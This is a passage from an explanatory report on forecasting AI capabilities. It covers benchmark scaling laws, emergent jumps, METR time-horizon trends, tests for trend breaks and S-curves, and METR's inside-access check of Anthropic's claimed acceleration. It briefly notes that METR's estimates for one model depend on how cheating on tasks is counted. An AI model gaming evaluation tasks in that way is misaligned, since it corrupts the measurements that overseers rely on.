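Bhagia and colleagues had also tried a one-step forecast, and found the two-step version better on MMLU and HellaSwag. The two teams' error figures don't show which method is better, because the teams extrapolated over very different ranges of compute. The Apple team's target models took at most 6.7 times as much compute as the largest models in the fit, while Bhagia and colleagues' targets took roughly 80 and 200 times as much as their largest ladder model.

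### Written answers

Most of these tasks ask the model to choose among given answers. In maths and coding tests, the model has to write the answer itself, and small models almost never succeed. OpenAI made an early forecast of coding performance for GPT-4, released in 2023. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI fitted a power law to the results of models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and extrapolated it to GPT-4. OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, which followed a smooth trend, although larger models did worse than smaller ones on some problems.

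Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a similar formula on Pythia, a family of eight open models from 2023. They let each model attempt 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems, many times over. Then they fitted:

−ln(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

The pass rate is the chance of solving a problem at least once in a given number of attempts. The team hid the GSM8K results of the model trained with the most compute and predicted them from models trained with progressively less. With one or 100 attempts per problem, forecasts were reliable when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. The error in −ln(pass rate) then levelled off at about 10%, so a true pass rate of 10% would be forecast as between about 8% and 13%. With 10,000 attempts,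 the fit needed models within about one and a half orders of magnitude.

A fit that predicts the next model well can still be badly wrong about the long run. With few attempts per problem, the fitted E₀ on GSM8K was about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above 14%. But the errors Krajewski and colleagues report for the same test imply that their larger models averaged nearly 60%, with at most about twice the compute of the largest Pythia model. A tenth of those models' training data came from a collection of maths solutions. Differences in prompting may explain part of the gap, but the low ceiling evidently came from how Pythia was trained.

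### When the law fails

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined Gadre and colleagues' results separately for all 46 tasks. As loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, stayed near chance before suddenly improving, showed no trend, or were too noisy to interpret.

The pattern for one task can also change with the test setup. On CommonsenseQA, Gadre and colleagues' scores rose and fell irregularly, while another team's followed a clean scaling law. One known difference is that Gadre and colleagues offered fewer answer options. The text used to measure loss matters too. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two different text collections on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a story. When they measured loss on web text, the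 models fell on the same curve, but when they measured it on code, one collection appeared clearly better.

The 39% figure is not a general failure rate. The models were small, and on tasks such as MMLU many were still close to guessing. Lourie and colleagues also counted sudden improvement as unpredictable, although a sigmoid can sometimes describe it. They tested how well a simple law fits each task, not how far off its forecasts are. Still, a forecaster can't assume that task scores will follow a simple law just because loss does.

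Part of the problem may be how researchers train small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied the training settings, such as the learning rate, for models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they found no law relating size and data to loss. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so poor tuning makes the small models look worse than they should and distorts the slope of the fitted trend.

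Their results concern loss, and the largest model they tested had only 268 million parameters. To get from loss to ability, they rely on earlier work showing that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if their loss is the same. Companies often change the data between model generations, and forecasters then have to refit the step from loss to ability.

### Why averages are easier to predict

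Gadre and colleagues predicted an average to within a point using the same models that showed no reliable trend on many single tasks. Averaging helps because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If the forecast errors on n tasks each have a standard deviation of σ, and any two of them have a correlation of r, the error in the average has a standard deviation of:

σ × √(r + (1 − r) / n)

If the errors on single tasks are 10 points and independent, the error in the average of 17 tasks is 2.4 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, it is 5.0 points, and adding more tasks cannot bring it below 4.5.

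Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts show both effects. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the forecasts were off by an average of 4.2 points on individual tasks, but would have been off by 2.8 points on the average score across all eight. Six of the eight forecasts were too low, so the errors only partly cancelled.

Averages also smooth out sudden improvements if these come at different amounts of compute on different tasks, but an average can still jump if many of its tasks test the same skill. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a 2020 forum post, pointed out that OpenAI's chart of GPT-3's average score curved sharply upward at the end mainly because 10 of the benchmarks tested arithmetic, where the largest models had suddenly improved. Weighting each category of tasks equally removed most of the acceleration.

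An average is of limited use to someone who needs to know about one ability, because a forecast that is right about the average of 17 tasks may still be 10 points off on the one that matters for a safety threshold.

### Sudden jumps

Researchers call abilities emergent when they seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The scoring rule can produce this effect without any sudden change in the model. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the answer counts as correct only if every step is right. If each step succeeds independently and at the same rate, the score is that rate to the tenth power.

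| Success rate per step | Score on whole problems |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

As the model's success rate on each step rises from 50% to 70%, its score barely changes. The score then rises from 11% to 60% as the success rate per step goes from 80% to 95%. A forecaster who tests the weakest model on 200 such problems will probably see no successes.

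Question format can have a similar effect. In one format, the tester checks which of several answers the model assigns the highest probability. In another, the model is given all the options and must respond with the letter of the correct one. Bhagia and colleagues used the first because it shows progress even in small models, whereas only models with at least several billion parameters can handle the second.

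Forecasters can avoid some jumps by predicting a smoother quantity, such as the probability of the correct answer or the logarithm of the pass rate. In the example above, the logarithm of the score is ten times the logarithm of the step rate, so it shows early progress that is hard to see in percentages. But forecasters still have to convert the prediction back into a percentage, and a small error in the smooth quantity becomes a large one where the score rises steeply. Lourie, Hu and Cho also cite work in which some improvements stayed abrupt under other measures.

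A gradual rise can also look like a jump when too few models fall in the middle of it. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto placed many public models on one scale and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth sigmoid. They could predict the rise from models weaker than Llama 2 7B.

### Fits across companies

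Losses are hard to compare between models from different companies because the companies divide text into tokens differently and measure loss on different text. Companies also often don't publish their losses. Forecasters therefore estimate a loss from published model sizes and token counts, which adds the errors in those figures to the forecast.

The 2020 post used the eight versions of GPT-3 to relate scores to loss, then used a scaling law to estimate how much compute a lower loss would need. It concluded that near-perfect scores on those benchmarks would take at least 1,000 times more compute. In April 2022, *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* added Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM to the chart. Its average score was right on the trend. Its score on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, was above the curve for that benchmark, and its scores in three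 categories were below their curves.

The match is less impressive than it looks. PaLM came two years after GPT-3, and its makers reported better methods, so the author thought it should have beaten a trend that assumed 2020 methods. The scaling law behind the compute axis was also out of date. Lourie and colleagues (2026) recount that an influential 2020 study recommended increasing parameters much faster than data, but a 2022 study found that both should grow at the same rate. Models built on the earlier advice were trained on too little data. The relation between loss and score may have been sound, but better use of data reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss.

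In 2023, Epoch AI tested such forecasts more systematically, using models from several developers. It fitted sigmoid curves to the scores of the less capable models and used them to predict the scores of the rest. On collections of tasks, forecasts one order of magnitude ahead had an average error of 6 percentage points, and the error grew with distance. For individual tasks, more than half the forecasts were off by less than 10%, but some were off by far more, especially on multiple-choice tasks. The individual-task forecasts were still more accurate than chance and than a simple average for each task.

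The study also forecast that models would pass 80% on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% chance that they would do so by 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If training compute grows 5x a year, it takes about 16 months to go from the first figure to the second.

Ruan and colleagues account for differences between companies by summarizing benchmark scores as a general factor, then relating that factor to compute within each model family. A single factor explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores among 77 models from 21 families. Within a family, it rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the line was about four times as steep for Meta's Llama 2 as for its earlier OPT family. A single curve fitted to all the models would describe neither family. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) builds such differences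 between families into the scaling law.

Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's results on agent tasks from models weaker than GPT-3.5. They used GPT-4's scores on simpler tests as the input, so they didn't need to know its training compute. This helps testers avoid an expensive evaluation of an existing model. For a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster must first predict the simpler scores, and a new model family may gain ability from compute at a different rate from any earlier one.

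### Reasoning models

Most of these results come from models that answered without long reasoning. GPT-3, PaLM, Pythia and Llama 2 all predate the reinforcement-learning methods described earlier, so the measured errors may not hold for current models.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) partly updated them in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. Instead of an average trend, they fitted a curve for the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute stay below. They fitted it to open models from one period and checked it against those from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. However, a share of 96% would mean that 4% of models scored above the curve, twice as many as intended.

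On hard maths problems, newer models scored above the curve more often, and the curve kept moving up. One would expect this if post-training improves maths scores without adding pretraining compute. A forecaster using the older curve would have underestimated the attainable maths score.

The test is also easier than it sounds, because each curve had to hold only for the next few months and only for amounts of compute it already covered. A flat line that did not use compute missed its target share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. Zhang and colleagues also tested newer open families, including Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, but their figures for how stable the curves are over time come from models released up to March 2025.

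In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) look for a better intermediate quantity than loss. They give the model a solution written by an expert and record how well it predicts each next token and how certain it is. From these records they compute 80 measures, some of which give more weight to rare words or to points where the model was uncertain.

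They tried the method on 18 reasoning models and six hard benchmarks in maths, science and programming. Loss on general web text ranked the models poorly, with a correlation of 0.36 between the predicted and actual order. A combination of the new measures reached 0.81 on benchmarks left out of the fit, although many of the same models appeared in both the fit and the test. Ranking models is also easier than predicting their scores. In a separate experiment, they used early checkpoints to predict scores after up to 18 times as much training compute, with roughly half the error of existing methods.

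An 18-fold range is narrow compared with the ranges in the ladder experiments. Patel and colleagues also note that earlier work had not tested scaling laws for scores on hard reasoning benchmarks like theirs. Neither 2026 study shows how accurately pretraining compute predicts the score of the next closed reasoning model.

### What a company can see

A company that trains its own models can avoid many of these problems. It knows the exact compute, measures every model's loss on the same text and keeps checkpoints from each run. It can also train a series of small models of increasing size with the data and settings planned for the large one. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's coding score this way, while outsiders had neither the small models nor the compute figure.

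Even open models rarely come with enough records. Schaeffer and colleagues used Pythia because it was the only public model family they knew of that met their requirements. Other families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3, lacked enough checkpoints or didn't disclose how many tokens each model was trained on. Patel and colleagues' method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to each token of a text. Companies can read these from their own models but seldom release them in full.

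Outsiders can't easily judge a company's own forecasts, however, because the company can publish the ones that came true and withhold the rest. The GPT-4 example therefore doesn't show how often such forecasts succeed. The company's advantage over outside forecasters also shrinks when it changes its data or training methods, because the smaller models it extrapolates from were trained the old way.

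A pretraining ladder doesn't cover the effects of post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that straight after pretraining, models scored close to the best attainable result on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro, but far below it on maths and instruction following. A company could therefore predict its next model's loss and knowledge scores well but still need separate experiments to forecast how much reinforcement learning will raise its maths scores.

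## Extending a trend through time

Forecasting benchmark scores by extending their trend over time doesn't require compute figures, but it assumes that compute spending, training methods and test practice will keep changing together as they have before.

A trend through time combines the effects of growing training compute and better algorithms, and the results in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allow a rough estimate of each. On the study's original scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms would have added about 0.3 units a year even with constant training compute, which leaves about 0.25 for growth in compute. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would fall to a little over half its old pace. But the estimate for algorithms ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the new pace could be anywhere from about a fifth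 to nine-tenths of the old one. The trend alone can't narrow that range, because compute and algorithms improved together.

### The choice of starting date

A trend's slope also depends on where the data start. In January 2026, METR (2026) gave three doubling times (the time in which a model's time horizon doubles), each based on a different starting year. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes, and a forecaster can extend each trend from there:

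horizon = 320 minutes × 2^(days since release / doubling time)

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Forecast for early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6x | 20 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9x | 39 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17x | 100 hours |

All three forecasts start from the same model, so the fivefold gap comes entirely from the slope.

The trend over the longest window depends heavily on a few old models. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) uses 15 frontier models from METR's data up to November 2025, and only three of them (GPT-2, a version of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) came out before 2023. These three supply nearly three-quarters of the spread in release dates used to estimate the slope. Starting in 2024 leaves ten models released within two years, which makes the slope's standard error about five times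 as large if horizons scatter equally around the line throughout.

The estimate for the same years can also change. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's later estimate of 88.6 days includes newer models and uses a new task suite, which may widen the measured differences between models. Given the slope Costa's audit found between the two suites, a doubling time of 107 days on the old suite would become 89 days on the new one.

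Part of the apparent speed-up may come from measuring progress by how long tasks take humans. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) re-estimated horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly rises with length between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models' horizons passed through most of this 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024. According to Lee, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes and o1, released in December 2024, had one of 40 minutes.

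From o1 to Opus 4.5, beyond the easy stretch, the time horizon grew eightfold in just under a year, doubling about every 118 days. At that pace, it would reach about 48 hours in early December 2026. The 118-day figure comes from only two models, but it suggests that the 88.6-day doubling time may be too short.

### What the latest measurements can settle

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, doesn't help much in choosing between the trends. The slowest trend predicted about 7 hours for that month and the fastest about 10. METR estimated 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours that includes both predictions.

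Claude Mythos Preview gives stronger evidence of fast growth. METR tested it in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours. The fastest trend reaches 16 hours in mid-April and the slowest in about October. However, METR considers its suite unreliable above 16 hours. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the figure requires only 50% success, and that Mythos was not far off the trend in the broader ECI.

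These results make the 20-hour forecast look too low, but they can't confirm the 100-hour one. Both values lie beyond the old suite's reliable range, and METR's three June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depend on how METR counts cheating. Newsroom America, citing METR's November update, reports exponential growth in some abilities, which could mean a doubling every 88.6 days or every 196.5 days. Kinniment and colleagues describe the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

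### Testing for a break

To test whether progress sped up, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, τ:

before τ: capability = a + b₁t

after τ: capability = a + b₁τ + b₂(t − τ)

The fitting procedure chooses τ as well as the slopes. It reports an acceleration if b₂ is more than twice b₁.

On real data, the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year at a breakpoint in April 2024. This was a 1.95-fold increase, just below the study's threshold. Epoch AI later found that the ECI rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The ECI uses the same method and much of the same data as the study, so this finding does not independently confirm the earlier result.

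On artificial data in which every model's progress suddenly doubled in speed, the test usually detected the change within two or three months at moderate noise. But it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of cases where there was none. This rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period. If one in five periods contained a real acceleration and the test caught all of them, about 60% of its alarms would still be false.

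Choosing the date of a trend break after seeing the data makes the evidence for the break look stronger than it is. If progress is steady but noisy, a forecaster who names one date in advance and uses a 5% significance test will wrongly find a break 5% of the time. If the forecaster could run ten independent tests on different dates and keep the most striking result, the chance of a false break would be about 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real increase is smaller, but a search over dates still needs a stricter test.

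It is also easy to find a cause for a break in a trend afterwards. Reasoning models are the usual explanation for this one, but the first, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. There are so few frontier models that the break's date is too imprecise to rule this explanation out. In the study, a forecast made in September 2024, a date chosen because reasoning models were just arriving, would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress.

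Later data are a fairer test, and so far they support a lasting change. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate of 14 ECI points a year since late 2024. If that is about 90% faster than before, the earlier pace was 7 or 8 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, though outsiders can't check it. Rodriguez describes another apparent break around October 2025, when the slope of Anthropic's internal scores doubled.

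The 2024 acceleration may not extend to every ability. Epoch AI found it on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models had no external tools. But that series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real acceleration.

### Exponential and S-shaped curves

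No quantity can grow exponentially forever. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues, a team mostly from the Wharton School, argued that METR's data fitted a slowdown at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve directly to the time horizons:

h = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. Growth in hours is fastest at the inflection point, where the horizon is half the ceiling. In the fit, that point falls on 6 June 2025. If the fit was right, horizons would never exceed twice their level on that date.

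GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection point, so the forecast implies a ceiling of less than about twice GPT-5's horizon. That horizon is about 3 hours on METR's newer suite, which puts the ceiling below about 6 hours. The estimates for Mythos Preview and for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in the same month as the paper, are noisy but hard to reconcile with so low a ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the forecast first in its list of wrong predictions that a trend would flatten, ahead of forecasts for solar power and birth rates.

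One weakness was that Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits a line to its logarithm. In METR's method, being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. In Ge and colleagues' method, a 30-minute error on a recent model counts 3,600 times as much as a 30-second error on an early one, so the newest few models largely determine the curve. Their curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The researchers acknowledge that these figures aren't directly comparable, because the two methods minimise different errors. Both figures also measure the fit to data already used, not the accuracy of a forecast.

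Their second model separates a base model's ability from the gains that reasoning adds:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, with estimated inflection points on 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Multiplying several staggered S-curves can provably produce a long period of roughly exponential growth that ends once the last curve flattens. To continue the trend, researchers would have to keep finding new techniques as important as reasoning.

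Ge and colleagues wrote that they were not offering a rigorous forecast of their own and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They gave the 2026 ICML conference version a less cautious title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

The failed forecast doesn't refute their broader point that past data can't rule out a plateau. In an invented example, a model has a horizon of 4 hours today. One curve doubles every four months forever, and two S-curves start at nearly the same rate but level off at different ceilings.

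| Date | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year ago | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Today | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| In one year | 32 hours | 31 hours | 22 hours |
| In two years | 256 hours | 204 hours | 52 hours |

METR's measurements are far too noisy to distinguish 30 minutes from 32 minutes, so past data can't be used to tell which curve is right. Even next year's difference, between 22 and 32 hours, would be hard to detect. By the second year, the curves give very different forecasts.

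A forecast that a trend will follow an S-curve is therefore credible only if it gives a reason for the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an epidemic, which slows as it runs out of people to infect, so researchers can predict the slowdown from the population size and transmission rate. AI has at least one identifiable limit of this kind. If post-training compute started at 1% of pretraining compute and grew tenfold every four months, the pace Epoch AI cited, it would match pretraining compute in eight months. After that, it could keep growing at that pace only if total compute did too. Any acceleration that came from shifting compute into reinforcement learning would then fade.

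For people who don't trust such models, Astral Codex Ten proposes a default called Lindy's Law, under which a trend should continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If AI's current trend began in 2019, the chance that it ends within two more years is 2 / (7 + 2), or 22%. But this method also depends on the starting date. If the trend began in April 2024, it had lasted about 2.7 years by December 2026, and the chance is 43%.

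Whether progress counts as exponential also depends on the unit, as the ECI's scale showed. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability, meaning a scale on which every extra unit is the same amount of improvement. Forecasters can predict when horizons will reach 100 hours without such a scale, but they need one to call growth in capability itself exponential.

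### A model of a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what would happen if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A measures algorithmic progress. If A doubles, a company gets the same result from half the training compute. E is the compute the company uses for experiments. More experiments speed up algorithmic progress, but each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last.

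After an adjustment period, A grows in proportion to E, with both growth rates measured in logarithms. The researchers also assume that training and experimental compute grow together. Because compute and time horizons had both grown at roughly constant rates since 2019, they infer that F is a power law, which gives:

growth in time horizon = c × growth in compute

If compute growth halves in logarithms, so does horizon growth, and the doubling time becomes twice as long.

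Much of this effect comes from the assumption that fewer experiments slow algorithmic progress. The researchers estimate that ten times more training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long if algorithms don't change, and that algorithms improve about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2x to 37x. If compute growth fell from 5x to 2.2x a year (half as fast on a log scale) while algorithms still improved 3.5x a year, horizon growth would fall by only 28%. In the model it falls by 50%, because algorithmic progress slows too.

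Adding human researchers to the second equation changes the result little. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45%, assuming OpenAI keeps hiring at its recent pace. But the model also assumes that AI can't speed up research much without extra compute. If it can, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest, horizons could keep growing quickly during a compute slowdown.

The researchers tested the relation between training compute and time horizon on two open model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, models differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. The slope should also be the same in both families. They estimated most horizons from scores on other benchmarks but measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

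After allowing for different starting levels, a single slope explained 90.6% of the variation across 30 data points. The trend flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest models with relatively little data for their size. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 94.9%.

The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families. It omits the link between experimental compute and algorithmic progress, which is the part of the model that matters most in a slowdown. The researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

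The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported by The Information. In these projections, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028, then more slowly. The forecast assumes that growth settles at the projected 2029–2030 rate.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the simple trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
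| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |

More distant milestones have longer delays because more of the remaining progress happens at the slower pace. If growth falls to a fraction s of its old rate at time T₀, a milestone due at a later time T is late by:

delay = (T − T₀) × (1/s − 1)

With growth cut in half, a milestone due one year after the slowdown arrives one year late, and a milestone due three years after the slowdown arrives three years late. In a version where extra compute brings shrinking gains, as the flattening in the test might suggest, AI reaches 50% success on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

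The choice of window affects even this model. Starting from Opus 4.5 and counting a month as 167 working hours, METR's 196.5-day doubling time puts one-month tasks in mid-2028. The 88.6-day doubling time puts them in early 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown would not delay them. The 2024 acceleration also challenges the model's assumption that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. That assumption fails if horizons began to grow faster without a similar change in compute growth.

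### What a fitted interval leaves out

A confidence interval around a trend normally covers uncertainty about the curve's parameters but not about its shape or starting date.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows how a forecast can depend on the way the trend is fitted. A single straight line through all the frontier models has a slope of 0.55 capability units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. If the slope is allowed to change in April 2024, it is 0.689 after that date, just above the first line's interval. Over three years, the steeper line predicts 0.42 more units of capability, which makes the predicted time horizon almost five times as long by the study's conversion.

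The forum post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating trends to METR's task results, and all four fit about equally well. The linear trend gives a 95% interval from June 2031 to October 2033 for the date when AI reaches tasks that would take a person 125 years. The quadratic trend gives July 2028 to March 2032. The linear interval spans 28 months, but the two together span 63, so the linear forecast alone understates the uncertainty. Adding a saturating curve could widen the range further, because its ceiling might lie below 125 years.

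When forecasters assign a probability to each model, they can include this uncertainty:

total variance = average variance within the models + variance between their predictions

An ordinary fitted interval leaves out uncertainty about which trend is right. METR's slowest and fastest trends, for example, differ by 2.3 doublings in early December 2026. Suppose a forecaster considers them equally likely, and each has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The total standard deviation is √(0.5² + 1.16²), or about 1.3 doublings, where 1.16 is half the gap between the trends before rounding. That is roughly two and a half times the standard deviation of either trend alone.

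The forecaster still has to choose the probabilities, and models that fit the past equally well give little guidance. More data make each fit more precise, but they reduce the disagreement between models only if they favour one model over another. To tell these two trends apart, METR would need to measure horizons between 20 and 100 hours reliably.

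## Checking a company's progress claim with inside access

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that drew on records outsiders don't normally see, including test scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached the company's safety threshold of two years of progress in one year. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic invited METR to examine the claim.

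### What METR could see

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The blogger Zvi quotes their list of what the company shared in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The list includes benchmark scores for internal models, training compute, past gains in the efficiency of training methods, headcount, lines of code and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, and two Anthropic researchers spent much of their time collecting data for the project and discussing it. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

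In exchange, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

METR doesn't accept payment from the companies it evaluates, but they do give it free tokens and access to models, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Zvi notes that the METR team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration.

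### From AECI scores to a factor of 1.9

The main published evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which adds internal tests and unreleased models. The acceleration is the ratio of two slopes:

acceleration = AECI points per year after October 2025 / AECI points per year before

METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, one year brings as much progress as 23 months did before. At the ends of the interval, it brings as much as 18 or 34 months did.

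METR's overall judgement was less precise than this interval. It wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within the team. An interval around a slope leaves out uncertainty about which models to count and where to place the break. When Epoch AI tested for a break in the industry-wide trend, it selected models in four different ways, such as counting only record-setters or only the main numbered releases. METR's ratios ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, depending on the analysis choices.

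With all developers' models in the fit, the ratio was 1.4. The gap may exist because Anthropic sped up more than its competitors, or because it had been progressing unusually slowly, so a return to a normal pace looks like a large acceleration. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

A rough comparison gives little support to the idea of a slow start. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the technical report that accompanies a model), Anthropic estimated its own rate of progress up to Claude Opus 4.6 at 13.6 AECI points a year. Epoch AI estimates the industry's rate since late 2024 at 14 ECI points a year. If a point means about the same on both indexes, Anthropic was already keeping pace with the industry. However, the indexes use different tests, and Anthropic's trend includes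 a few months after the supposed break.

### One jump or a faster pace

Anthropic's own earlier estimate, in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was lower, at an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, August–September and September–October.

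These models matter because the released ones can also be explained more simply, by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to the Opus 4.7 card, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7, a later and less capable model, scored 1.0 point above that trend, within the normal error.

Outsiders disagreed about how large the jump was. Todd read Anthropic's chart as showing about six months of progress in 2.2 months, while Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated more than eight months of progress in two. It converted the gain into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would have raised it from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87 hours. METR's later measurement of "at least 16 hours" neither confirmed nor ruled out an increase that large.

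A reader commenting on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump came from model size. If Anthropic's best model became much larger, the AECI would jump once and then return to its old slope.

An invented example shows how scores from later models can be used to distinguish a jump from a faster pace. Before the break, a company gains one AECI point a month. Four released models follow, and the score jumps at the second. The company also has two unreleased models, and the table gives two possible sets of scores for them.

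| Months after the break | Points gained, single jump | Points gained, lasting speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (released) | 4 | 4 |
| 6 (released) | 12 | 12 |
| 8 (released) | 14 | 14 |
| 10 (released) | 16 | 16 |
| 11 (unreleased) | 17 | 22 |
| 12 (unreleased) | 18 | 24 |
| **Acceleration, released models only** | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| **Acceleration, all models** | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The accelerations come from the best-fitting straight line that starts at zero at the break. With only the released models, the line is 1.7 times as steep as before, even though the company gained one point a month both before and after the jump. Including the unreleased models lowers the estimate towards 1 if there was only one jump, and raises it if the faster pace continued.

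At Anthropic, the estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9, which is limited evidence against a single jump. It comes from a handful of models, and the rise is small relative to the interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Another one-off gain in summer 2026 would also look like a lasting speed-up until more models followed.

Adding unreleased models can also bias a slope. A company finishes a model some time before releasing it, so a fit has to date every model by the same event. Suppose the last model in the example would be released two months after the company finished it. It gained 2 points a month if dated by completion, but only 1.7 if dated by release. A forecaster who dates old models by release and new ones by completion would therefore overestimate acceleration.

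### Compute and other inputs

According to the findings Zvi quotes, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic did use more compute, but the earlier trend already included steady growth in compute, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up.

This finding required inside access. McCandlish's later statement on Claude's training compute gives only an upper limit for most 2026 models, so outsiders can't calculate a growth rate from it.

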